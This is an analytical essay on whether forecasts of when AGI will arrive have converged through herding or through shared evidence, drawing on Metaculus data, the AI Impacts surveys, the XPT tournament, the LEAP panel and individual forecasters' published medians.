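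The narrowing since December 2024 therefore can't be compared with the no-herding benchmark, which needs the spread between forecasters. But the benchmark can still be used to estimate how much convergence to expect without herding. Suppose the published IQR is a typical forecaster's own uncertainty, as it roughly would be if the site takes a weighted median. On the logarithmic scale, counting from December 2024, the IQR shrank by 34% by mid-2026. If shared evidence caused all of this narrowing, the spread between forecasters' central dates should have shrunk by 57% without any imitation (because 0.66² is about 0.43). So even if somebody obtained the individual forecasts and found that disagreement had halved, that alone would be no reason to suspect herding.

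Metaculus holds the individual forecasts. For *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) obtained those for resolved questions on request. Their data link every forecast, including revisions, to a numbered forecaster, but their agreement with Metaculus forbids them to share the data. They studied 2,005 yes-or-no questions and needed to know the outcomes, which rules out both AGI questions. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the individual AGI forecasts. Such an analysis would be fairly simple, because measuring disagreement does not require an outcome. A researcher could take each person's median at a few dates, calculate the IQR of those medians at each date, and repeat the calculation for people who forecast on every date.

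The missing quartiles from 2020 to 2023 should be easier to recover. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used data files containing current and past community predictions for each question, and Metaculus still supplies the community prediction through its data interface, under the label "recency_weighted". The recovered quartiles would extend the tables back to 2020, but only for the combined curve.

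### The visible consensus

*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts, notes that Metaculus shows forecasters the community's median and quartiles. On the AGI questions, the community's figures appear in a table beside an empty column for the user's own. Metaculus' *FAQ* says that users can switch the community prediction off, but doesn't say how many do.

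Some forecasters admit to using the community median. One who was active on the weak question in 2022 had a median of 2034 when the community's was 2042, and said that they tended to "defer somewhat to the community". They moved to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both hold conversations and play games. The weak question requires one system to do both, and they had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities. Deference had probably made their 2034 forecast later, but they still responded to new evidence, even though doing so took them much further from the consensus.

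The page also shows people's reasons. By March 2026 the strong question had 650 comments and a list of "key factors" that users vote on, such as a Chinese war with Taiwan or AI companies failing to get funding. Forecasters who converge after reading these may have learned something rather than herded, but the published curve looks the same in both cases.

Forecasters may now be copying AI models instead of one another. If many people consult the same model, their forecasts could converge without anyone looking at the community prediction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether the errors of language models had spread into Metaculus' community predictions. The community predictions tended to move in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but the correlation disappeared after the analysis removed the movement that both had made towards the truth. This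 is only mildly reassuring, because a minority of copiers would barely move the median, and Metaculus forecasters have little reason to defer to the models, since even the best one tested had about twice their error score. The method also works only on questions whose answers are known, so nobody can apply it to AGI yet.

### Scores that may never arrive

On ordinary questions, forecasters can improve their scores by copying others. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this for scores that compare a forecaster's squared error with everyone else's. Suppose three people give an event chances of 40%, 50% and 90%, and a fourth, who knows nothing about it, enters their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier's squared error is 0.16 and the others' average is 0.207. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.36 and 0.407. The copier's error is lower by 0.047 in both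 cases, which is the variance of the three forecasts.

Copying thus raises a forecaster's score most when people disagree, and not at all once they all agree. Metaculus has since changed its scoring, but its "peer score" also compares each forecaster with the rest, and someone who copies the average still outscores the typical forecaster for a similar reason. The 2021 paper also notes that people who forecast for fun would soon get bored of entering the community median, which is a reason to expect less copying than the scoring implies. Those who do copy it also tend not to revise their forecasts, which makes the consensus slower to react to news.

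The argument is weaker still for AGI. If AGI is decades away, most of today's forecasters will have lost interest or died before they learn their score. A forecaster who copies others therefore has almost nothing to gain or lose in score, and copying saves effort. The quicker rewards are social. Every Sunday Metaculus honours the six best comments of the past week, and votes from readers who say a comment changed their mind count for 40% of the ranking. That gives people a motive to argue against the consensus, which could just as easily produce anti-herding.

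Late scoring can also narrow the spread, even if forecasters don't imitate each other. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AGI will arrive in 2029 can be rewarded that year, but one who correctly predicts 2070 must wait until 2070. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster who wants the best score should therefore exaggerate the chance of early dates. To do this optimally, the forecaster multiplies their honest probability for each date by a discount factor that shrinks as the delay grows, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

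The effect is easiest to calculate for people who think AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. If an optimist's honest median is 10 years away, a sceptic's is 30, and both discount the future by 5% a year, the optimist should report 5.8 years and the sceptic 9.5. Their reported medians differ by less than 4 years instead of 20, though neither has looked at the other's forecast. The optimist's reported IQR also shrinks, from 16 years to 9.

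Hoga and Lehmann found signs of this behaviour in the Metaculus data. They compared questions that resolve on a fixed date, such as elections, with questions that can resolve early if the event happens. Among 202 active forecasters, events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 33% on fixed-date questions and 36% on questions that could resolve early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast on questions that could resolve early was 79%. Differences in topic did not explain the gap. The gap also reversed on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which counts against the idea that forecasters simply expect too much change.

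Most of those forecasts were for events less than a year away. Over decades the incentive is stronger, but people are also more likely to ignore such a distant reward, and Hoga and Lehmann suspect that most forecasters care too much about honesty to exploit it fully. A steady bias of this kind would also make the spread too narrow in every row of the tables, but it wouldn't make the spread shrink from one row to the next. Nor can it explain why the strong question's IQR rose during 2025.

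### New members and recent forecasts

The arrival of new forecasters is a simpler explanation for sudden changes. In the spring of 2022, the number of people forecasting on the weak question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, and the median forecast dropped from 2042 to 2036. Several impressive AI papers had just come out, so existing forecasters had good reason to revise. But the papers also drew attention to the question, and people who start forecasting AGI after exciting news probably expect it sooner than people who don't.

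Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which increases the influence of newcomers. Its rule of thumb is that about √n new or revised forecasts are enough to change the community prediction substantially, which is 17 when n is 284 and 44 when n is 1,900. If none of the original 284 forecasters revised their forecasts, the 70 newcomers would have had 87% of the total weight under the weighting described earlier, so the six-year drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

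The same calculation applies to the apparent convergence of early 2025. Between the December and February captures of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the number of forecasters rose by 62, or about 4%. If nobody else had revised, those 62 people would have held 56% of the weight in February. Some of the earlier forecasters surely revised, which lowers the figure, but nobody outside Metaculus can tell by how much. By August another 242 people had joined, so the people with the most influence on the curve in December may have had very little by then.

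Newcomers do not always narrow the curve. The IQR widened from February to October 2025 while membership kept growing. A newcomer whose distribution is unusually broad, or who expects AGI very late, has as much extra weight as an enthusiast.

Edits to the question can have a similar effect. By March 2026 the strong question no longer set a minimum score for every exam subject. Removing that requirement makes very late dates slightly less likely, so some of the narrowing at the late end could come from the change in wording.

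### A forecast of other people's forecasts

Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked participants to predict the AGI arrival date that a group of leading forecasters would give on that day. It opened in July 2020 and closed on 26 April 2022, about nine weeks before the answer was due. The 81 participants only had to match other people's forecasts, so they did not need to know when AGI would arrive.

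The final median forecast on Metaculus was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. This was a poor forecast, since the answer was June 2030, about five years before the median and 11 months before the lower quartile. The interquartile range of more than nine years was also surprisingly wide for a prediction of an opinion that the leading forecasters would state within weeks.

Old forecasts may account for part of the width, since the question had been open for almost two years and some participants may never have updated theirs. Some of the error came from later news. Gato came out in May, after the question had closed, and led at least one forecaster on the weak question to move their forecast by eight years. The participants may also have relied too much on the community median for weak AGI, which was about 2036 that April, close to their answer of 2035. The best forecasters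 need not agree with the whole site.

One question with 81 participants can't settle much about herding, but it does show that people with a strong incentive to match their peers could still misjudge them by years, because they had to guess what those peers would say. The two main AGI questions display the median forecast, so forecasters there don't have to guess.

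## The spread of answers in surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Researchers who take the AI Impacts surveys answer in private and see no running consensus, so they have less opportunity to copy one another than Metaculus forecasters do. The best-known results come from curves that combine the researchers' forecasts, but for the 2023 survey we can separate disagreement between respondents from each person's own uncertainty.

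### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, writes in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the questions have stayed almost identical. The biggest change came in 2023, when her team began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. This seems to have had little effect on the central dates. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues differed by three months on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and by about six years on full automation of labor (FAOL). They don't report whether the two groups' forecasts were equally spread out.

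AI Impacts has published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The announcement includes no HLMI dates, and an earlier central date would not show whether the researchers' forecasts had converged.

Private answers are not completely independent. The invitation emails link to earlier surveys, and by Grace's account the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Respondents could look up the previous consensus before answering. But few can have simply repeated it in 2023, because the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in 14 months.

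### The combined curves

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three answers has this density at t years from the survey:

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The shape k controls how lopsided the curve is, the scale θ stretches it, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the cumulative curve and the three answers. For someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 fit well, with the curve reaching those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years. Grace and colleagues then average everyone's cumulative curves, year by year.

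The table shows when the averaged curves reach 10% and 50%. The ratio compares the time from the year of the survey to each of those dates.

| Survey | Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | Gap (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | 36 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 2016 | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 | 102 | 6.1 |
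| 2022 | FAOL | 2050 | 2164 | 114 | 5.1 |
| 2023 | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 79 | 6.6 |

The HLMI gap shrank by almost half, which looks like convergence, but the ratio rose slightly. The rise is too small to mean much, because the published dates are whole years and moving the 2023 survey's 10% date by up to six months either way could change the ratio from 6.0 to as little as 5.3 or as much as 6.9. The curve has moved closer, and its width has stayed about the same in proportion to its distance.

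All these figures are widths of an aggregate, and the thinner confidence band on the 2023 chart reflects only the larger sample.

### How far apart the researchers are

AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot". Adamczewski shows how much by giving percentiles of the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The percentiles are in years from the survey and cover only the half of respondents who were asked to answer in years.

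| Question | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years to a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Years to a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years to a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years to a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Each row shows disagreement between people. The middle 70% of respondents put the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving between 7 and 50 years away, a range of 43 years. If the answers form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interquartile range is about 27 years. The middle column shows roughly how unsure a typical respondent was, although there may be no one who gave all three median answers.

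On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation between respondents' central dates for HLMI was about 0.95, and a typical respondent's own standard deviation was about 0.90. For FAOL the figures were 1.11 and 0.36, so respondents disagreed three times as much as their own uncertainty would suggest. The HLMI answers are roughly at the benchmark model's limit for people who share a prior, but the FAOL answers are far beyond it. The FAOL respondents must therefore have started from different assumptions, understood the question or the evidence differently, or been much too sure of themselves. Because each respondent's uncertainty about FAOL was so narrow, the probabilities may have clustered near zero and near 100%, as Adamczewski found, even if respondents did not form separate camps.

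By the same numbers, the variance of the HLMI aggregate is about 1.71, of which 0.90 comes from disagreement between respondents and 0.81 from each respondent's own uncertainty. A bell curve with that total variance would have a ratio of 5.3 between its 50% and 10% times, close to the published 6.0. The ratio would have been only 3.2 if everyone had agreed on the central date, and 3.7 if the standard deviation between respondents had been half as large.

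A large fall in proportional disagreement should therefore have been visible in the published HLMI curves. The ratio was 5.0 in 2016 and 6.0 in 2023, so researchers probably did not converge much in proportional terms, unless they also became much less sure of their own dates. The gap in years shrank mainly because researchers expected HLMI sooner.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives median FAOL answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 2023 medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The time to 90% fell from four times the time to 10% to two and a half times, so the typical respondent had apparently become surer. If shared evidence had caused this, the standard deviation between respondents should have fallen by about 56% under the benchmark. The combined FAOL curve shows no such fall, and its ratio rose slightly. Herding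 would produce the opposite, but the 2016 figures are weak evidence because only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, about half of them in this version, and they evidently favored round numbers.

A proper test would compare the same percentiles in every round. AI Impacts has posted the anonymized answers for both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but Adamczewski analysed only the later one. About 230 people gave years for HLMI in 2022, and 875 did in 2023. Samples of that size are large enough to detect a change of roughly 10% in the standard deviation between respondents on the logarithmic scale.

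Standard deviations in calendar years are not comparable between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because Grace and colleagues handled "never" differently. In 2022, they replaced it with the latest year that any other respondent had given. In 2023, they replaced it with 100 million years. This hardly affects the medians, but it explains the mean of 784,000 years to a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL). About 390 people answered that version of the question, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

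The rounds also surveyed different people. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which recontacted some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, was the first survey on AI progress to return to an earlier group, as far as its researchers knew.

Some of the disagreement is regional. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. Asian-educated researchers also gave significantly earlier dates than North American ones in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. The persistence of the regional gap over seven years suggests that researchers have not all adopted the same view, though people within each region may still copy one another.

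### Disagreement created by the wording

AI Impacts assigns the versions of its questions at random, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. In 2023, the forecast for HLMI was 17 years away with one version and 34 with the other. The raw answers show the same twofold difference. The median respondent gave 20 years when asked how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, but those asked for the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years gave 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40.

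For some milestones, answers to the two versions of the question barely overlap. Adamczewski points out that, for retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. Among those asked for a year, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL answers is even larger. It was about 70 years in 2023 and has been more than 60 in every survey. Adamczewski treats the two questions as different framings of the same event. If an analyst pooled equal numbers of HLMI and FAOL answers from the table above, the choice of question would account for just over a quarter of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities would account for about 12% of the variance in the HLMI answers, if the two groups' answers were equally spread out.

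Such effects don't create a false trend as long as each round uses the same mix of questions. They suggest that few respondents had already copied a date from someone else, because a person who had accepted a famous forecaster's prediction of 2040 would give an answer consistent with 2040 in either version of the question. Respondents might still have picked up a vaguer idea from others, such as "a few decades", and turned it into different numbers depending on the question.

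Articles that report the surveys' forecasts usually give only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those reported only the HLMI forecast of 2047, and one also reported the FAOL forecast of 2116. Someone who defers to AI researchers will therefore probably adopt the 2047 date without knowing about the later one.

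Adamczewski gives both questions equal weight in one headline forecast. He also replaces the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's answers. In one of the worst gamma fits, a respondent's 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years became 99.98%. But most of the gamma fits were acceptable, so the flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast. His choice of the median curve over the average changed it much more.

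| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

The last curve combines two questions whose central dates are more than 60 years apart, yet it is narrower than either of the others, largely because a median curve leaves out most of the disagreement between people. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the average, but very high confidence in another change, shading the range that contains the middle half of the individual curves so that readers can see this disagreement.

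### How much researchers think they disagree

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

The raw answers suggest more disagreement than that. Of the respondents asked to give a number of years, around 15% put the 50% date 7 years away or less, and around 15% put it at least 50 years away. These dates differ from the median of 20 years by a factor of two and a half or more. Perhaps that difference did not seem large to people who were very unsure themselves. Or respondents may not have known how varied their colleagues' views were, which would have made it hard to copy the consensus accurately.

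More than half of the respondents also said that they differed at least moderately from the typical researcher, so they evidently felt no strong need to conform on an anonymous form. They might behave differently in public, where their answers could affect their reputations. If researchers herd to protect their reputations, anonymous surveys will miss it.

### Forecasters who argued for four months

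Surveys record what people think before they have discussed the question with one another, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had participants discuss their forecasts. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages, in which they made forecasts, joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised. The organizers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. For distant events they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

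In one question, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a set of tests harder than those in Metaculus' weak question but easier than those in its strong one. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' median dates rose by 35%.

The superforecasters' convergence could be imitation, learning or both. If nobody became surer of their own date, the benchmark model gives an imitation weight of 0.38, meaning people moved 38% of the way towards the group's average. But if the discussion gave everyone the same new information, and each person's own standard deviation fell by about a fifth, the whole drop in spread could have occurred without imitation. The scoring rule also rewarded people for paying attention to one another's opinions, which makes the convergence harder to interpret.

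The experts' divergence is weaker evidence than it appears, since only nine AI experts answered the question. If their dates were spaced five years apart from 2030 to 2070, moving only the latest one to 2091 would raise the standard deviation by 35%. On another question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among the five AI experts who answered.

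The two groups remained far apart after discussion, with final medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. They disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, but most of all on AI. The superforecasters had moved closer to one another but still disagreed with the experts, so the tournament may have produced convergence within each group, which a single measure of all participants tends to hide.

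The superforecasters also did not adopt the most visible public consensus. When the tournament ended on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI, both much earlier than 2060. The teams discussed other people's opinions, and their written summaries list them among the reasons for both earlier and later dates. One reason given for later dates was that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. The forecasters who gave this reason had considered the consensus and discounted it, which is a reasonable use of other people's forecasts.

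Wording affected the answers here too. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain such large differences. An analyst who used one question in one round and the other in the next could easily mistake the effect of wording for a change of opinion.

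### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced the conditional AGI forecast discussed earlier, with a median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

These quartiles appear to describe a typical expert's uncertainty. The Institute reports them as a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065, which are points on one forecaster's distribution. They do not mean that a quarter of the experts had central dates before 2039, and they don't show how far apart those dates were.

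The superforecasters' median was 2047, three years before the experts'. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median had been 14 years later than the experts'. The two groups may have moved closer together since 2022, but the LEAP question defines AGI differently and excludes arrival after 2100, so the comparison is only suggestive.

LEAP provides better evidence of change on a different question. In the summer of 2025 and again in wave eight, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

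The experts also seem to have moved closer to one another. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The rise in their average explains almost none of this increase. If the levels they favoured formed a bell curve around the average, its standard deviation would have to fall by about 30% to put 53% of them at level 8.

Part of that convergence could be herding, because the Institute had published the first round's forecasts and panellists could read them before answering again. But everyone had also seen the same new evidence from nine months of AI progress, and both groups moved towards predicting greater impact. Individual changes were more mixed than the averages suggest. 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

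These answers concern AI's importance, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. The Richter-scale question was the first that LEAP had repeated, so the panel's data cannot yet show whether its members' AGI dates have converged. If the Institute asks the AGI question again, it could compare each member's two dates to see whether the members who started furthest from the published median moved towards it.

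## The spread among named forecasters and modelers

A few people have published AGI dates under their own names for years, usually with reasons. Their records show how far each person's forecast moved and why, which Metaculus and the anonymous surveys don't. But the group is tiny, its members talk to one another, and they aren't a random sample.

### The published medians

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median, by date of forecast |
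|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Ajeya Cotra | 2020: 2052; 2022: 2040 |
| AI that passes a hard Turing test | Samotsvety | 2023: 2043 |
| AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Daniel Kokotajlo | Nov 2023: 2027 |
| Same | Ajeya Cotra | Nov 2023: 2036 |
| Same | Ege Erdil | Nov 2023: 2063 |
| Automated Coder | Daniel Kokotajlo | Jan 2026: late 2029; Apr 2026: mid-2028; Aug 2026: Nov 2027 |
| Same | Eli Lifland | Jan 2026: early 2032; Apr 2026: mid-2030; Aug 2026: Jan 2030 |
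| Same | Brendan Halstead | Aug 2026: Jan 2029 |

The first two rows come from a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Samotsvety's test compares the system with a human from the top 5% who can consult experts. The *Automated Coder* arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

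Kokotajlo has also given medians for AGI since 2018, and Lifland since 2021. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects these medians. Both forecasters now define AGI as *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Even one person's forecasts are not always comparable. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median moved 12 years earlier, partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Kokotajlo's median went from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, but the 2050 figure is a guess based on the 40% chance he gave to arrival by 2040, and the 2030 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

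Newspapers are a poor source for forecast revisions. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that The Guardian and others had compared its old most likely year with a newer median-based figure. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so the comparison exaggerates how much the forecasters changed their minds.

### How the models produce their dates

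Epoch AI reviewed five models. Their medians were 2052, 2064, two dates beyond 2100 and one beyond 3000.

Cotra's *biological anchors* model gave the earliest date. It estimates that training a transformative system would take between about 10²⁴ and 10⁵² operations, based on comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime or by all of evolution. It then forecasts when a developer could afford that much computation, which depends on better algorithms, cheaper chips and willingness to spend.

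A simplified version shows what happens when forecasters share these inputs. Suppose effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold every g years. If the largest training run so far used 10^C operations and AGI needs 10^R, then:

Time remaining = g × (R − C)

Two people who disagree about R by three orders of magnitude have medians 3g years apart, or 9 years if g is 3. If new data convince both that g is 1.5, the gap halves to 4.5 years, even though they still disagree about R by the same amount. The ratio between their estimates of the time remaining doesn't change.

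The *semi-informative priors* model, by Tom Davidson, ignores how AI works and treats the history of the field as a series of failed trials. If the first trial had a 1-in-k chance of success and n trials have failed, then:

Chance that the next m trials also fail = (n + k − 1) ÷ (n + m + k − 1)

This reaches 50% when m equals n + k − 1. With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020 and k set at 100, the wait is 163 years, which puts the median at 2183. With k at 2, which is Laplace's rule of succession, the median is 2085. Davidson averaged over many such choices, including trials that depend on the amount of research instead of the calendar, and got a median beyond 2100. A benchmark result that moves a compute-based forecast by years may not affect Davidson's at all.

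The other three models use different inputs. One extrapolates the number of major discoveries in AI and relies on a guess about what fraction of the necessary ones researchers have made. Another estimates how many times the world economy will double before it shifts to a new mode of growth. The third forecasts when engineers could simulate a whole human brain, which depends on hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience.

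The AI Futures Project's recent models rely on measurements of current AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is u today, must reach U for an Automated Coder, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, then:

Months remaining = d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

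Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up AI research. It has two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on METR's *time horizons*, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

A forecaster's choice of model can affect the predicted date more than the inputs do. Samotsvety gave a much earlier date in 2023 than in 2022, and Epoch AI attributes a large part of the change to Samotsvety's members putting more trust in detailed models such as Cotra's and less in ones such as Davidson's. If many forecasters switched in the same direction, their dates would converge even without new evidence about AI.

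### Three people and one milestone

In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median forecast of 4 years. Cotra, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, said 13 years, and Erdil, of Epoch AI, said 40.

The three forecasts have a range of 36 years and a standard deviation of 19. The highest is ten times the lowest, and the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 1.15, somewhat more than the 0.95 among AI researchers who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence that year. But the organizer invited these three forecasters because they disagreed, so their spread doesn't show how much other forecasters disagreed.

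All three took Cotra's kind of model seriously. Kokotajlo called it basically his starting point, but thought AGI would need a few orders of magnitude less computation than she estimated. Erdil said he would more or less agree with her if he fully accepted the compute-based approach. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think it had captured most of what mattered, and if it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI. The 27-year gap between Erdil's and Cotra's forecasts therefore came mostly from how far each trusted the model.

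Cotra also said she gave the most weight to the opinions of a forecaster named Carl, because he seemed to have been right most often when they disagreed. His timelines were longer than Kokotajlo's and slightly shorter than hers. Deferring to someone with a better record pulls medians together, but it isn't herding.

The three-person spread can't be updated past 2023, since neither Cotra nor Erdil seems to have published a later median for this milestone. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he had treated as nearly equivalent to this milestone, was December 2030. If the other two had kept their 2023 dates, his move to a later date would have reduced the range from 36 years to 33 and the ratio from 10 to about 8.

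Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts cover a longer period, although their milestones matched only in 2023. Their medians were 22 years apart in late 2020, 11 in 2022 and 9 in November 2023. The gap shrank by more than half, but the ratio of the longer time remaining to the shorter was 3.3 in 2020, 2.6 in 2022 and 3.3 again in 2023.

A sample of three people can show almost nothing about a wider population. The 95% bootstrap interval for the 2023 range runs from 0 to 36 years, which excludes no possible value. If an analyst drew three people at random in 2023 and another three later, from a population whose dates are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation would have to fall to less than a sixth of its first value for the drop to be significant at the 5% level.

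### Two co-authors over five years

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer the longest comparison. In the table, a forecast that gives only a year is treated as the middle of that year, as in the AI Futures Project's chart. The April 2026 figures apply a shift of about a year and a half, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported for both Kokotajlo and Lifland.

| Date | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Gap (years) | Ratio of time remaining |
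|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 4.9 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 | 4.2 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 | 3.0 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 | 2.1 |
| January 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | 4 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | 4 | 2.3 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts converged on both scales up to April 2025, when they published *AI 2027* together. Lifland's forecast moved by 29 years and Kokotajlo's by one.

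Most of the reasons Lifland gives for changing his forecast are shared evidence. In 2022 he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in late 2024 AI systems did better than he expected on a test of research engineering. But in mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, and he recalls that this was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. This is the closest thing to an admission of herding in the record, though he may also have picked up arguments or inside knowledge from the same people. He had previously discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to hold them already.

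Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic also influenced Kokotajlo. When he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument they were developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

After *AI 2027* came out, both men moved their forecasts later and then earlier again, as did many other people. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes timelines shortening in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, lengthening in the second half of the year, and shortening again that December, when programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising at a steady pace since September 2024, faster than before. The swings in opinion were therefore larger than the changes in that measure. They would not show up in the spread, because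 people who all move by the same number of years stay equally far apart.

### Shared data or deference

The April 2026 revision shows how much METR's data can explain. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier. In January both estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR released a new version of its measurements and results for newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

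If every doubling takes the same time, the wait shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Kokotajlo's wait of about 3.8 years becomes 2.8, and the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. That gives roughly May 2028, and his new median was mid-2028. The same calculation accounts for 1.1 of the 1.6 years by which Lifland's date moved. Their full model is more complicated, but the revisions are about as large as the new data would suggest, which leaves little for deference to explain. The two men also used the same doubling time before the update and different ones after it, which copying would not produce.

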